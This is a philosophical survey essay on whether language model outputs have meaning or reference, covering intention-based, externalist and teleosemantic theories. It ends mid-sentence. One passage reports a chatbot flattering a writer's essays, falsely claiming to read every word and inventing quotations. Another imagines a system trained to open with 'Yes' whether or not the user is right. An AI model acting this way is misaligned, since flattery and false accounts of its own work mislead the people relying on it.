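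They then argue that a model can't have even these states. A tokenizer splits text into frequent strings of characters, so its tokens need not be units of meaning. "Bat" also gets the same number and the same vector in both senses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the vector can't distinguish the senses. But that is true only of the starting vector, before attention modifies it, and Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models go on to distinguish fine-grained word senses.

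Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply with their point that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. They note that the same kind of network can also be trained on protein sequences or brain scans. In their view, it has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. But a network trained on English ends up with different weights from one trained on proteins. A nerve cell also doesn't register whether its input began in an eye or an ear, yet people still see and hear.

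They also argue that, since models are trained to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens, and any intentions would be to predict the next one. This argument comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole answer for being correct.

In their most detailed comparison, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street and that the university is nearby, and says so because she wants to give an honest answer. They say a model has only stored information about sequences of tokens, and no memories of the places or the route. It also draws its tokens partly at random, so it might give two answers that contradict each other, whereas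 Sita would express the same belief even if she chose different words on another day.

The random draw is a real difference, although a developer can switch it off. The claim about memory is harder to assess from a description of the procedure, because a stored representation of the route could guide every token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for their second premise mostly from how tokenizers and training work. But they define an implicit intention as an internal state that explains what a speaker says, so researchers would have to look at a trained model's hidden states to find out whether it has one. Whether the evidence of planning shows such a state is a separate question.

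Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, for reasons closer to Grice. Reinforcement learning from human rankings rewards texts that people like, whether or not they get a particular thought across. They imagine a system that prefers to begin with "Yes" whether or not the user is right. The rankings also come from paid raters rather than the chatbot's current user, but a Gricean intention has to aim at changing that user's mind through her recognition of the intention. It is therefore doubtful that training requires such intentions, though they might develop anyway.

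Grice's standard is much more demanding than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. It requires intentions towards an audience, which even a robot that knew rivers well might lack. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's looser standard, contact with things matters more than it first seems to. They deny that models have the right intentions partly because models learn only from text, and so can't intend to refer to things. If a model's internal states were about bats and led it to produce the word "bat", the model would have much of what they require of Sita.

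### Ersatz meaning

Even if language model outputs are meaningless, they seem meaningful, and people learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader, Sita, would naturally read it as English and take "bat" in whichever sense came to mind. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent speaker had written it, though if pressed she would agree that the trail meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term "ersatz meaning" for meaning that readers attribute through this kind of pretence.

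The pretence is useful with chatbots. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But you know what you asked, and the answer is relevant only if "bat" refers to the animal. That reading is also more likely to teach you something. On their view, a reader who thought of cricket bats wouldn't strictly have misunderstood the answer, because there was nothing to understand, but she would have chosen a reading that was less likely to be useful to her.

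This explains how readers choose an interpretation better than it explains why that interpretation is so often true. The ant's trail is no guide to what is in the window, but a chatbot's answer about bats is usually accurate. That must have something to do with the people who wrote about bats in the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could compare the answer to tree rings, which show a tree's age although nobody meant anything by them. But you can count tree rings without knowing a language, whereas you can learn about bats from the answer only if you take its words in their English senses. This suggests that English conventions connect the answer to the facts as well as to the reader.

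Stone and Stojnić also think we need real meaning to say what is wrong with bad answers. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them warmly and assured her that it was reading every word, then attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call the assurance false only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that it is false on its most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find such wording cumbersome, and worry that the same reasoning would imply that the meaning of the doctor's stray message is an illusion too.

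Guinzburg would have had equal warning about the quotations from either description. The descriptions differ more on what justifies a reader in believing a chatbot when it is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if a chatbot asserts nothing, its output isn't testimony, and they leave open how people gain knowledge from it. If the output isn't testimony, a reader couldn't trust it as she would someone's word and would need another reason to believe it, such as the chatbot's record of accurate answers on the subject.

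## The argument that a model's words refer through the people who use them

Most people who talk about Napoleon know very little about him, and none of them has met him. They can still say true or false things about him, because they got his name from other people. Some philosophers think a language model's words can refer to things in the same way, even if the model has never had contact with them. They rely on externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as where the word came from.

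### How ignorant speakers refer

Philosophers associate Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell with an older theory, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Saul Kripke argued against this theory in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. One of his examples is the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Richard Dedekind discovered the standard axioms of arithmetic before Peano did, but the only thing many people have heard about Peano is that he discovered them. On the description theory, these people are talking about Dedekind whenever they say "Peano", and what they say about the axioms is true. It is much more natural to say that they are talking about Peano and have made a mistake.

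Kripke's alternative starts with parents who name a baby. They talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that he is a famous physicist, and be unable to tell him apart from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects him to the man. Kripke adds the condition that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

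Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about general words in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids.

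### The ant and the text message

Externalism doesn't imply that anything shaped like a word refers. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam describes an ant whose trail in the sand looks like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and didn't set out to draw him. It wouldn't refer to Churchill if it happened to spell his name, either.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen ask in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) whether a model's output is more like the ant's trail or a message from a friend. They imagine ants whose path happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts you the same sentence after reading it in an article, knowing nothing else about Peano. Luke has said something false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, while the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen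 argue that the cases differ because Luke's use of "Peano" goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself.

They think a model's use of the name could also trace back to Peano. People had already used the strings in the training text to talk about things, so these aren't the bare strings assumed in the argument that text alone gives no contact with things. If everyone had called Peano "Rossi", a model would write "Rossi" when asked about his axioms, whereas the ants would have left the same trail.

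The argument assumes that a model can belong to a speech community, and it's unclear what that takes. It might be enough that the model got its words from people who used them in a certain way. Kripke's condition suggests that the model would also need an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be very lightweight, because many speakers couldn't describe it. It would be a general intention to take part in the community's language, without any thought about who Peano was. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have this intention.

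Putnam himself used the ant to argue that a machine's words don't refer to things. He imagined a machine that could hold a conversation but had no senses, and said that its talk of apples no more referred to apples than the ant's line referred to Churchill. The machine's designers had dealt with apples, but he thought that connection was too weak because the machine would keep talking the same way if all the apples disappeared. This standard seems too strict, since we still talk about Napoleon, who disappeared long ago. People would also write about the disappearance of apples, and models trained on that writing would talk about apples differently.

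Critics of the argument from speech communities include Hattiangadi and Schoubye; Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025); and Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024). The table traces Peano's name from his birth to a chatbot's answer and shows where each critic objects.

| Step | What happens | Who objects, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A boy is born in northern Italy in 1858, and his family call him Giuseppe Peano | Ostertag: a word's history doesn't by itself settle what it names |
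| Passing the name on | Colleagues, students and historians learn the name and write about him | Baggio and Murphy: people refer to things, but words don't |
| Training | A company trains a model on what they wrote | Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and Ostertag: the chain continues only if whoever receives the name intends to use it in the same way |
| Output | A user asks about the axioms, and the model writes "Peano" | Hattiangadi and Schoubye: nothing settles which bearer of a shared name the model's word refers to |

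### Water and oxygen

On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, "water" refers to H2O because H2O, and not XYZ, is in the history of our word. Ostertag replies that oxygen is in that history too, since water contains it. So the history explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen.

He considers several ways to make the explanation more precise. One is that we defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only for pure H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, but one who is studying the effects of isotopes may not. We would probably have to mention what speakers believe or can tell apart to explain which of these uses the rest of us defer to, and an account that relies only on a word's history can't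 do that.

Names have the same problem. When Peano's parents named him, both the boy and his nose were present. Something must have made "Giuseppe Peano" the name of the boy and not of his nose, presumably what his parents had in mind.

This is a good objection to the claim that history alone explains reference. It is a weaker objection to the claim about models, because the parents settled what the name refers to in 1858 and a model doesn't have to settle it again. Even if people's thoughts fixed the reference, a model might inherit it without having such thoughts. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if inheriting a reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

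### Does deferring take an intention?

Kripke uses the aardvark to show that hearing a name and then using it isn't enough to refer to its original bearer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that you defer to other people's use of a name only if you intend to. In their version of the Peano example, Lucy reads the false sentence on a web page and repeats it to her maths teacher. She needn't think explicitly about the page's author. It is enough that she acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page and is disposed to use his name to express thoughts containing that concept. If she later gave her pet aardvark the same name, her use of it for the pet would involve a second concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models can't have such concepts, for the reasons given in their main argument about speakers' intentions.

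Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words can refer anyway. He thinks Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that a new user keeps using the name as others did. People usually do this by intending to, but they need the intention only when they first pick up the name. Afterwards they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it for something else. Koch argues that a model's design replaces the first intention, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training text. A model without intentions also can't decide to use a name differently later.

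Koch says this design rules out cases like the aardvark. That is a little too strong, since a user can tell a chatbot about her aardvark Napoleon, and it will use the name for the aardvark during that chat. But the chatbot would be following her usage, so the example doesn't show a model departing from other people's use of a name.

Ostertag reads Kripke differently. Kripke occasionally spoke of a causal connection between a name and its bearer, but he explained how speakers pass a name on by describing what they intend. Koch replaces that intention with something that has the same effect. This is legitimate if the intention mattered only because it kept the usage constant, since anything else that does so should be just as good. But if it mattered because referring is something people do on purpose, no design can replace it.

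The disagreement about Lucy is smaller than it looks. As with Sita and "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that Lucy have an internal state that leads her to use the name. Training on text about Peano might give a model a similar state. They would deny that the model's state was a concept of Peano, but the dispute would then be about whether hidden states have content, no longer about deferring.

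Other philosophers reject parts of Koch's argument. Millière and Buckner describe an account by Pepp, who drops the requirement of an intention. She argues that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on, and supports this with how children use language and with cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but thinks its outputs can still be true or false because of what people designed it to do. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach based on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch has replied in defence of the causal theory.

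### Parrots, photocopiers and scraps of newspaper

If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a parrot that has learned to say "Peano" from its owner seems to refer to Peano. One response is to require more than repetition, such as belonging to a speech community. Another is to treat the parrot as a kind of recording. On this view, the parrot's word refers to Peano, as the same name does in a photocopied biography, but the parrot hasn't said anything about him.

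Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model isn't enough like a photocopier for its outputs to inherit meaning. Lederman and Mahowald had suggested that a model's outputs do inherit meaning, partly because training makes them depend on what people can understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the text had contained the same strings, training would have produced the same weights, and the model would have given the same answers. They conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany meaning rather than to meaning itself.

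But a photocopier would fail this test too, because it would make the same copy of *Silent Spring* if Rachel Carson had written the book in English\*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopier's copies are meaningful. An externalist would expect this result, because the copy would mean what Carson's words meant in English\*, just as "water" on Twin Earth refers to XYZ.

A more important difference is that a photocopier reproduces whole sentences, while a model can write sentences that nobody has written before. If you cut a newspaper into single words and draw "Peano", "taught", "in" and "Bologna" out of a hat, each scrap has a history that goes back to a journalist, but it's hard to believe that the four scraps together make a claim about Peano. If they don't, a sentence needs more than words with the right histories. A model's sentence has more, because the order of its words depends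 on how people combine words to talk about things. Kripke's theory doesn't settle whether that is enough to make a claim, because it is about names rather than sentences.

### One name, many bearers

Kripke's theory also has trouble with names whose reference changes by accident. "Madagascar" seems to have been a name for part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use it as other people did, so on Kripke's account it should still refer to the mainland. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so on Evans's account the name refers to the island.

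Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted this idea in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories about human speakers may need to change before they apply to machines, and they remove beliefs and intentions from this one. On their account, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. For "Peano", that source is the mathematician, even if some of the information about him is false.

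Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. A model has one vector for it. If no single person is the dominant source of what the model learned, the name refers to nobody. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, the name refers to the boxer even when a chatbot uses it to give another Muhammad his credit score.

The credit score shows that Cappelen and Dever can't appeal to training alone, since the information about this customer presumably reached the chatbot through the prompt or the bank's records. They could say that the reference depends on the dominant source of the information that led to this answer. The single vector is only the starting vector, so it is no more of a problem here than it was for "bat". Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He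 accepts that words can inherit their reference from the training text, but argues that a historical chain doesn't explain how a model selects the right information about a place in a given context.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, more basically, that most effects don't represent their causes. A lamp post can be the dominant cause of a dent in a car, but the dent doesn't refer to the lamp post. Cappelen and Dever speak of information that a system receives, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model stores any information about people or places. To answer them, Cappelen and Dever would have to explain what makes a hidden state carry information about Peano, rather than merely result from text about him.

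### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy reject the idea that a word can carry a link to the world from one speaker to the next. As internalists, they think a word's meaning depends on the concepts and mental processes it triggers in a person. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give your mind the same data. The main difference is that you suspect Luke wants to tell you something, and you interpret his message accordingly. Following P. F. Strawson, they say that people, rather than words, refer to things. They say models can't refer either, because they lack the mental structures that connect language with the world in people.

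Part of their case is about words other than names. It isn't obvious what object "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, but a model doesn't seem to have one in the relevant sense. Even if "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, "Peano taught in Bologna" is true or false only if "taught" and "in" also mean something. Koch extends his argument to some general terms, and conventions of English might explain the other words, but a chain of speakers that ends at a named object can't explain every word in the sentence.

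Baggio and Murphy also argue that ordinary sentences don't match events in the world in any simple way. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they think these sentences reflect how people conceptualise the scene. An externalist can answer that there were two chases, one skilful and one not.

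If Baggio and Murphy are right, Luke's word doesn't refer to Peano any more than a model's does. Their objection is therefore mostly to externalism itself. They also want to be able to say that a model's claims are false, since otherwise the truth of its output would depend on who interpreted it. They suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even though the model can't refer to electrons, because the summary would be about whatever the same text would be about if a person had written it. This gives Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they want, because the subject of the text would still depend on how people use the word "electron".

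### Referring without understanding

In a later paper, Kripke described two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other says that he is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but the speakers are using it to refer to Smith. Philosophers call the first semantic reference and the second speaker's reference. Koch argues only that a model's words have semantic reference, and he leaves open whether the model itself ever refers to anything.

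If the argument works, a chatbot that writes "Peano taught in Bologna" has produced a false sentence about Peano, provided the other words also have their usual meanings. A reader who takes the name to refer to him is reading it correctly and isn't projecting. The argument doesn't cover names that a model invents, because nobody passed those on to it.

The argument also doesn't show that the model understands what it writes. Externalists developed their theory to explain how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Luke refers to Peano, though his only belief about him is false. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg accepts that a model's words can inherit meaning from a linguistic community but denies that models have the original intentionality, or underived aboutness, that conscious understanding requires.

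Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance, however fluent and accurate it was. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that its words wouldn't refer to anything, because nobody had used the strings in its training data to refer. But suppose the trails matched human-written text letter for letter, and a second model was trained in the same way on that text. The two models would have the same weights, so they would give the same answers about arithmetic and could work out the same things about Peano's axioms, even though only the second model's "Peano" would refer to Peano.

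## The argument that training gives a model's internal states content

Even if "Peano" refers to Peano because of how people used his name, the model's hidden states might not be about anything. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers think training gives those states content of their own. They disagree about whether this content comes from the relations among the states or from the states' links to the world.

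### Concepts without objects

Most postage stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could issue glass ones, or stamps too small to see. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, add that intelligent ants might use pheromones. You would accept all of these as stamps, though you had probably never thought of them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the objects a word applies to can't determine your concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. The concept depends on payment, letters and delivery, and changes when they do. When credit cards appeared, for example, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

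Piantadosi and Hill therefore defend a conceptual-role theory. The theory also fits words for things we can't point at, such as "justice" and "wit". We can work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, even though the city has no king. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately, and people can use it without knowing what any of them ultimately is. Van Duijn and colleagues mention "prime number" and "quark" as further concepts that aren't directly grounded in perception.

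If this is right, a model has part of the meaning of "stamp" once its hidden states for stamps, letters and delivery are related in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill think it can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. Researchers can't determine from the training data or the training objective whether a particular model has learned these relations, so they have to examine its internal states. Piantadosi and Hill thought the evidence in 2022 already supported the view that models had partly learned them. In a survey that year, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

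Piantadosi and Hill argue that an incomplete concept can still have meaning, and don't claim that models have complete human concepts. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as people once didn't know that water was H2O. The word "water" still had meaning for those people, and learning some chemistry made the concept richer.

Water is also a difficult case for Piantadosi and Hill, because Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that the relations among a person's concepts don't always determine what a word refers to. They accept that reference matters for some concepts, and treat it as an optional part of conceptual role. But if reference matters for "water" or "Warsaw", something other than relations among hidden states has to determine what those words refer to. The same may be true of abstract words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people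 learn what "democracy" means through social practices, which are also part of the world.

### How a state can be wrong

An internal state can't simply be about whatever causes it, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose a state occurs in your brain whenever you see a dog. In poor light, a horse might cause it too. We want to say that you have mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it is about dogs and badly lit horses, and you have made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

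Teleosemantics, a family of theories developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others, explains what an internal state represents by what the state is for. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the thumping noise is only a side effect. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning. Internal states can have functions for the same kind of reason. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and they kept this habit because most of those things were flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

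Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière require two things for referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it is about:

1. The state carries information about something in the world because of a causal connection, which may be long and indirect.
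2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Selection here includes learning as well as evolution. The system also has to use the information. Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody notices, but it can represent fire to you only if you use it to find out about fires.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland, and a hidden state in one of its layers leads it to answer "Warsaw".

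The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because a model's training text depends on which city is the capital, just as it depends on where there have been floods. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this indirect link to the one between most people and enriched uranium, which people can think about without ever having been near it.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) has doubts about such indirect links because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. This would be a serious problem if every use of "Warsaw" had to indicate that Warsaw was nearby, but the connection can instead hold between the city and the text as a whole. Novels and mistakes make that connection less reliable but don't eliminate it, since what people write about Poland's capital still depends on which city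 it is.

There is also some evidence that models use a state of this kind. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models an example pairing France with Paris and then asked for Poland's capital. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the hidden state, which changed their answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector on other prompts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism, but where it did work, later layers were using the result.

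For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is fine-tuning for accuracy. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Given "Warsaw" and "Kraków", they choose "Warsaw" because it is the capital of Poland. Training then reinforces the internal states that led to that answer because they carried the right information about Poland. On a teleosemantic theory, this makes carrying that information their function.

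A state that has a function can fail to perform it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it for a while, and nobody retrains the model.

| Answer after the move | As a prediction of what people write | As an answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | Right | Wrong |
| "Kraków" | Wrong | Right |

If the model's only task were to predict text, "Warsaw" would still be a success. But fine-tuning for accuracy gave it another task, and by that standard its hidden state now misrepresents Poland. A false answer counts as an error only because the state was supposed to get something right, so the error doesn't show that the model's states lack content.

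The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should make this difference. He calls it a relatively marginal procedure and points out that it isn't why current models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with being impressive, since the internal states of very simple animals have content too. Fine-tuning also changes the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, so it is misleading to think of it as a filter on top of a finished model.

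Grindrod still has a point, because the state that leads to "Warsaw" probably exists before fine-tuning and may hardly change during it. A teleosemanticist has to say that the state gains its function when training keeps it for the right reason. Similarly, in evolution, the first animal with a useful mutation has it by accident, and the trait gains a function only once it has helped the animal's descendants survive.

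Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the even stranger consequence that a model could give the same answers as a fine-tuned chatbot without its internal states being about anything. This would be true of an untrained model whose randomly set weights happened to match the chatbot's exactly, because no process would have selected its states. Landau and Keren describe a similar verdict by the philosopher Nicholas Shea about Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. In both cases, content would begin to appear once the copy started learning from feedback.

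On this theory, nobody could tell from a model's weights alone whether its states have content. They would also need to know how the model got those weights. Someone who thinks content should help explain what a model does would see this as a reason to reject the theory, because two models with the same weights do the same things even if their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a model's history explains why some of its outputs count as mistakes.

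### Why pretraining is a weaker case

During pretraining, the correct prediction is whichever token came next in the text, whether or not the sentence was true. Williams suspects that people mention Australia together with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. A model that learned which names often appear together could predict a great deal of text without tracking which cities are capitals.

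Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes select for states about the world anyway. People can express a single fact in an enormous number of ways. A model that memorised all those sentences would need far more capacity than one that represented the fact and used it to predict them. Efficient prediction therefore favours states that track what the text is about. The two find this argument most convincing where strict rules govern the text, as in records of board games, and expect it to hold only in some areas of ordinary language.

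They also suggest that a prompt can set a task of this sort. In one experiment, researchers gave models a few colour words with the numbers that specify each colour on a screen, and the models had to continue the pattern. Whether the numbers a model gives for cyan are right depends on what cyan looks like. If the model adjusts its processing to the task as it reads the examples, some of its states might briefly acquire a function that concerns colours, with no change to the weights. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, since the selection would have to happen within a single run of the model.

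Williams agrees that a pretrained model could represent the facts as a step towards predicting text, even false text. To continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then move away from it. It might instead rely only on which words occur together. He proposes testing this by changing the hidden states to match the real capitals more closely, separately changing them to match common word pairings more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more. "Helps" should mean that the model predicts text better if it has only been pretrained, or that more of its answers are true if developers have fine-tuned it for accuracy.

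### Images, robots and agents

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body for its states to be about the world, since fine-tuning a text-only model for accuracy can be enough. They also argue that images and a body aren't enough.

Their example for images is CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and words. This seems to conflict with what they say about pretraining. Photographs of dogs vary as much as sentences about dogs do, and the most efficient way to match thousands of these photographs with captions might well be to track dogs. If efficiency can give a text model's states a function that concerns the world, it's not clear why efficiency couldn't do the same for CLIP's states.

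The argument about bodies is more persuasive. In a system called SayCan, a language model turns a request like "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into steps that a robot can carry out, such as finding a sponge. Its developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so nothing the robot did could change the model's states or give them new functions. The developers of RT-2 did train the model to produce a robot's actions. If a state registers where a cup is, and training reinforces it because it helps the arm grasp the cup, the state gets a function that concerns the cup. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the newest robot models are interesting because their training combines perception, action and success in this way.

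One question in the same post is which part of an AI agent has content. The candidates include the underlying model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, and the loop in which the agent uses its tools over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts might get their content in different ways.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The next day, an agent looks up the capital, saves the answer in a file, and uses it an hour later to address a letter. The model's weights still favour "Warsaw", but the saved note determines where the letter goes, even though no training process selected that note. Perhaps training gave the model's states the function of carrying information from web pages, and the note gets its content from those states, much as a diary entry gets its content from its writer. In that case, the theory would have to cover the note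 as well as the model.

### Controllers, raters and breeders

Two readers raised objections in the comments below the blog post. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that a thermometer correlates with the temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated chain of causes changes nothing in principle. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, which engineers also tune until it works well. Such a controller can keep an oven at a set temperature by adjusting the heat whenever the reading is too high or too low.

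The thermometer is the easier example to answer, because it does nothing with its reading. The oven controller uses its reading, and people selected its settings for success, so Coelho Mollo and Millière should probably accept that one of its states is about the oven's temperature, and that the state misrepresents the temperature if the sensor breaks. This fits their view that nerve cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them. But if an oven controller's states have content, then content is very common, and finding it in a chatbot is little evidence about whether the chatbot understands anything.

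Stegemann also denies that causes and functions could ever constitute meaning. That would rule out every theory that explains meaning through them, including theories about animals. Kryszak sees this difficulty and asks how the chemicals in our own brains come to mean anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more narrowly that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only in a system already organised to use its states. This objection matters more for explaining how representation first arose than for a trained model, where researchers can change a state and see whether later layers respond.

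Cojocariu argues that a model is connected with the world only through the people who rate its answers. Frogs that snap at pellets go hungry, so over time natural selection favors frogs that make fewer such mistakes. A model that gives false answers about Poland is corrected by low ratings, and only the raters have any contact with Poland. In his view, teleosemantics is credible because it explains animals that have to feed and flee, and it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for what they write.

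But human choices can give an animal's states a function too. Hunters have bred dogs to find birds by smell, yet the state that a scent produces in the dog is about birds, not hunters. Cojocariu could reply that the dog smells the bird, whereas the model never encounters Warsaw. He thinks that grounding consists in such encounters, as when a cat tracks a mouse, or a child gets to know cats before learning the word "cat". If he is right, no test of what a model writes could show that it is grounded. This is a different account of grounding, and it has to explain how people who have never encountered uranium can think about it. Perhaps they learn about it through words that their experience has already grounded, as with Harnad's zebra.

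Training rewards what raters approve of, which causes another problem. If the raters all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that says "Sydney" gets the reward. The disjunction problem arises again here, because raters are usually right about capitals, and so the model's training history seems to fit two functions equally well, tracking capitals and tracking what raters believe.

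Williams's account of the frog suggests that the answer depends on which property explains why the behaviour persisted. If raters look up each capital, the facts explain their ratings, but if they choose whatever sounds most confident, confidence explains them, and training selects for states that track what sounds right. The theory can therefore give different results for two chatbots, or for two subjects within one chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about accuracy to subjects where fine-tuning emphasised it. They add that rewards for being helpful can also depend on the world, since advice has to work to be helpful. When a program runs the model's code and checks the result, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But real training mixes many kinds of reward, and it would be hard to establish what any particular state in a commercial chatbot was selected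 for.

### Content that doesn't match our concepts

Even the frog's state may not correspond to any human concept. Williams leaves open whether the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects, and the frog's evolution might not determine which. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the content of a model's states could be partly or even entirely "alien". A model might track features of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but don't match the categories people use, even though people wrote its training text.

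For example, a state might be about the city that a quiz would accept as a country's capital, rather than the capital itself. The two are nearly always the same, so ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the difference. Questions about Bolivia might, because people disagree about whether its capital is Sucre or La Paz.

A mismatch between the content of a model's internal states and the English meaning of its words would complicate the claim that the words get their meaning from those states. If the state behind "Warsaw" doesn't have quite the same content as the English phrase "capital of Poland", a reader may understand the sentence correctly by the conventions of English and still be wrong about what the state represents. She would be projecting a human concept onto the model, even though its state has content.

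### Referential profiles

In June 2026 Rhee proposed an account that gives the relations among words a larger role in referential grounding. He agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that such relations aren't enough by themselves and that a model can be linked to the world through people. But he objects to what he calls referential atomism, the idea that a word or a state "hooks onto" a single thing.

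A person who hears "Paris" may think of the French government, the Louvre or a childhood holiday, depending on the conversation. Rhee calls the whole organised set of these connections a referential profile. It includes what a speaker can infer about Paris, what she must distinguish it from, and which claims about it she should correct. Two people can have very different memories of Paris and still talk about the same city, because their profiles overlap enough for them to correct each other.

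On Rhee's account, a model has no such memories, but what people write contains traces of their profiles, and training turns these into numerical relations. Part of this follows from how softmax works. After each prediction in pretraining, the algorithm calculates a number for every token in the vocabulary:

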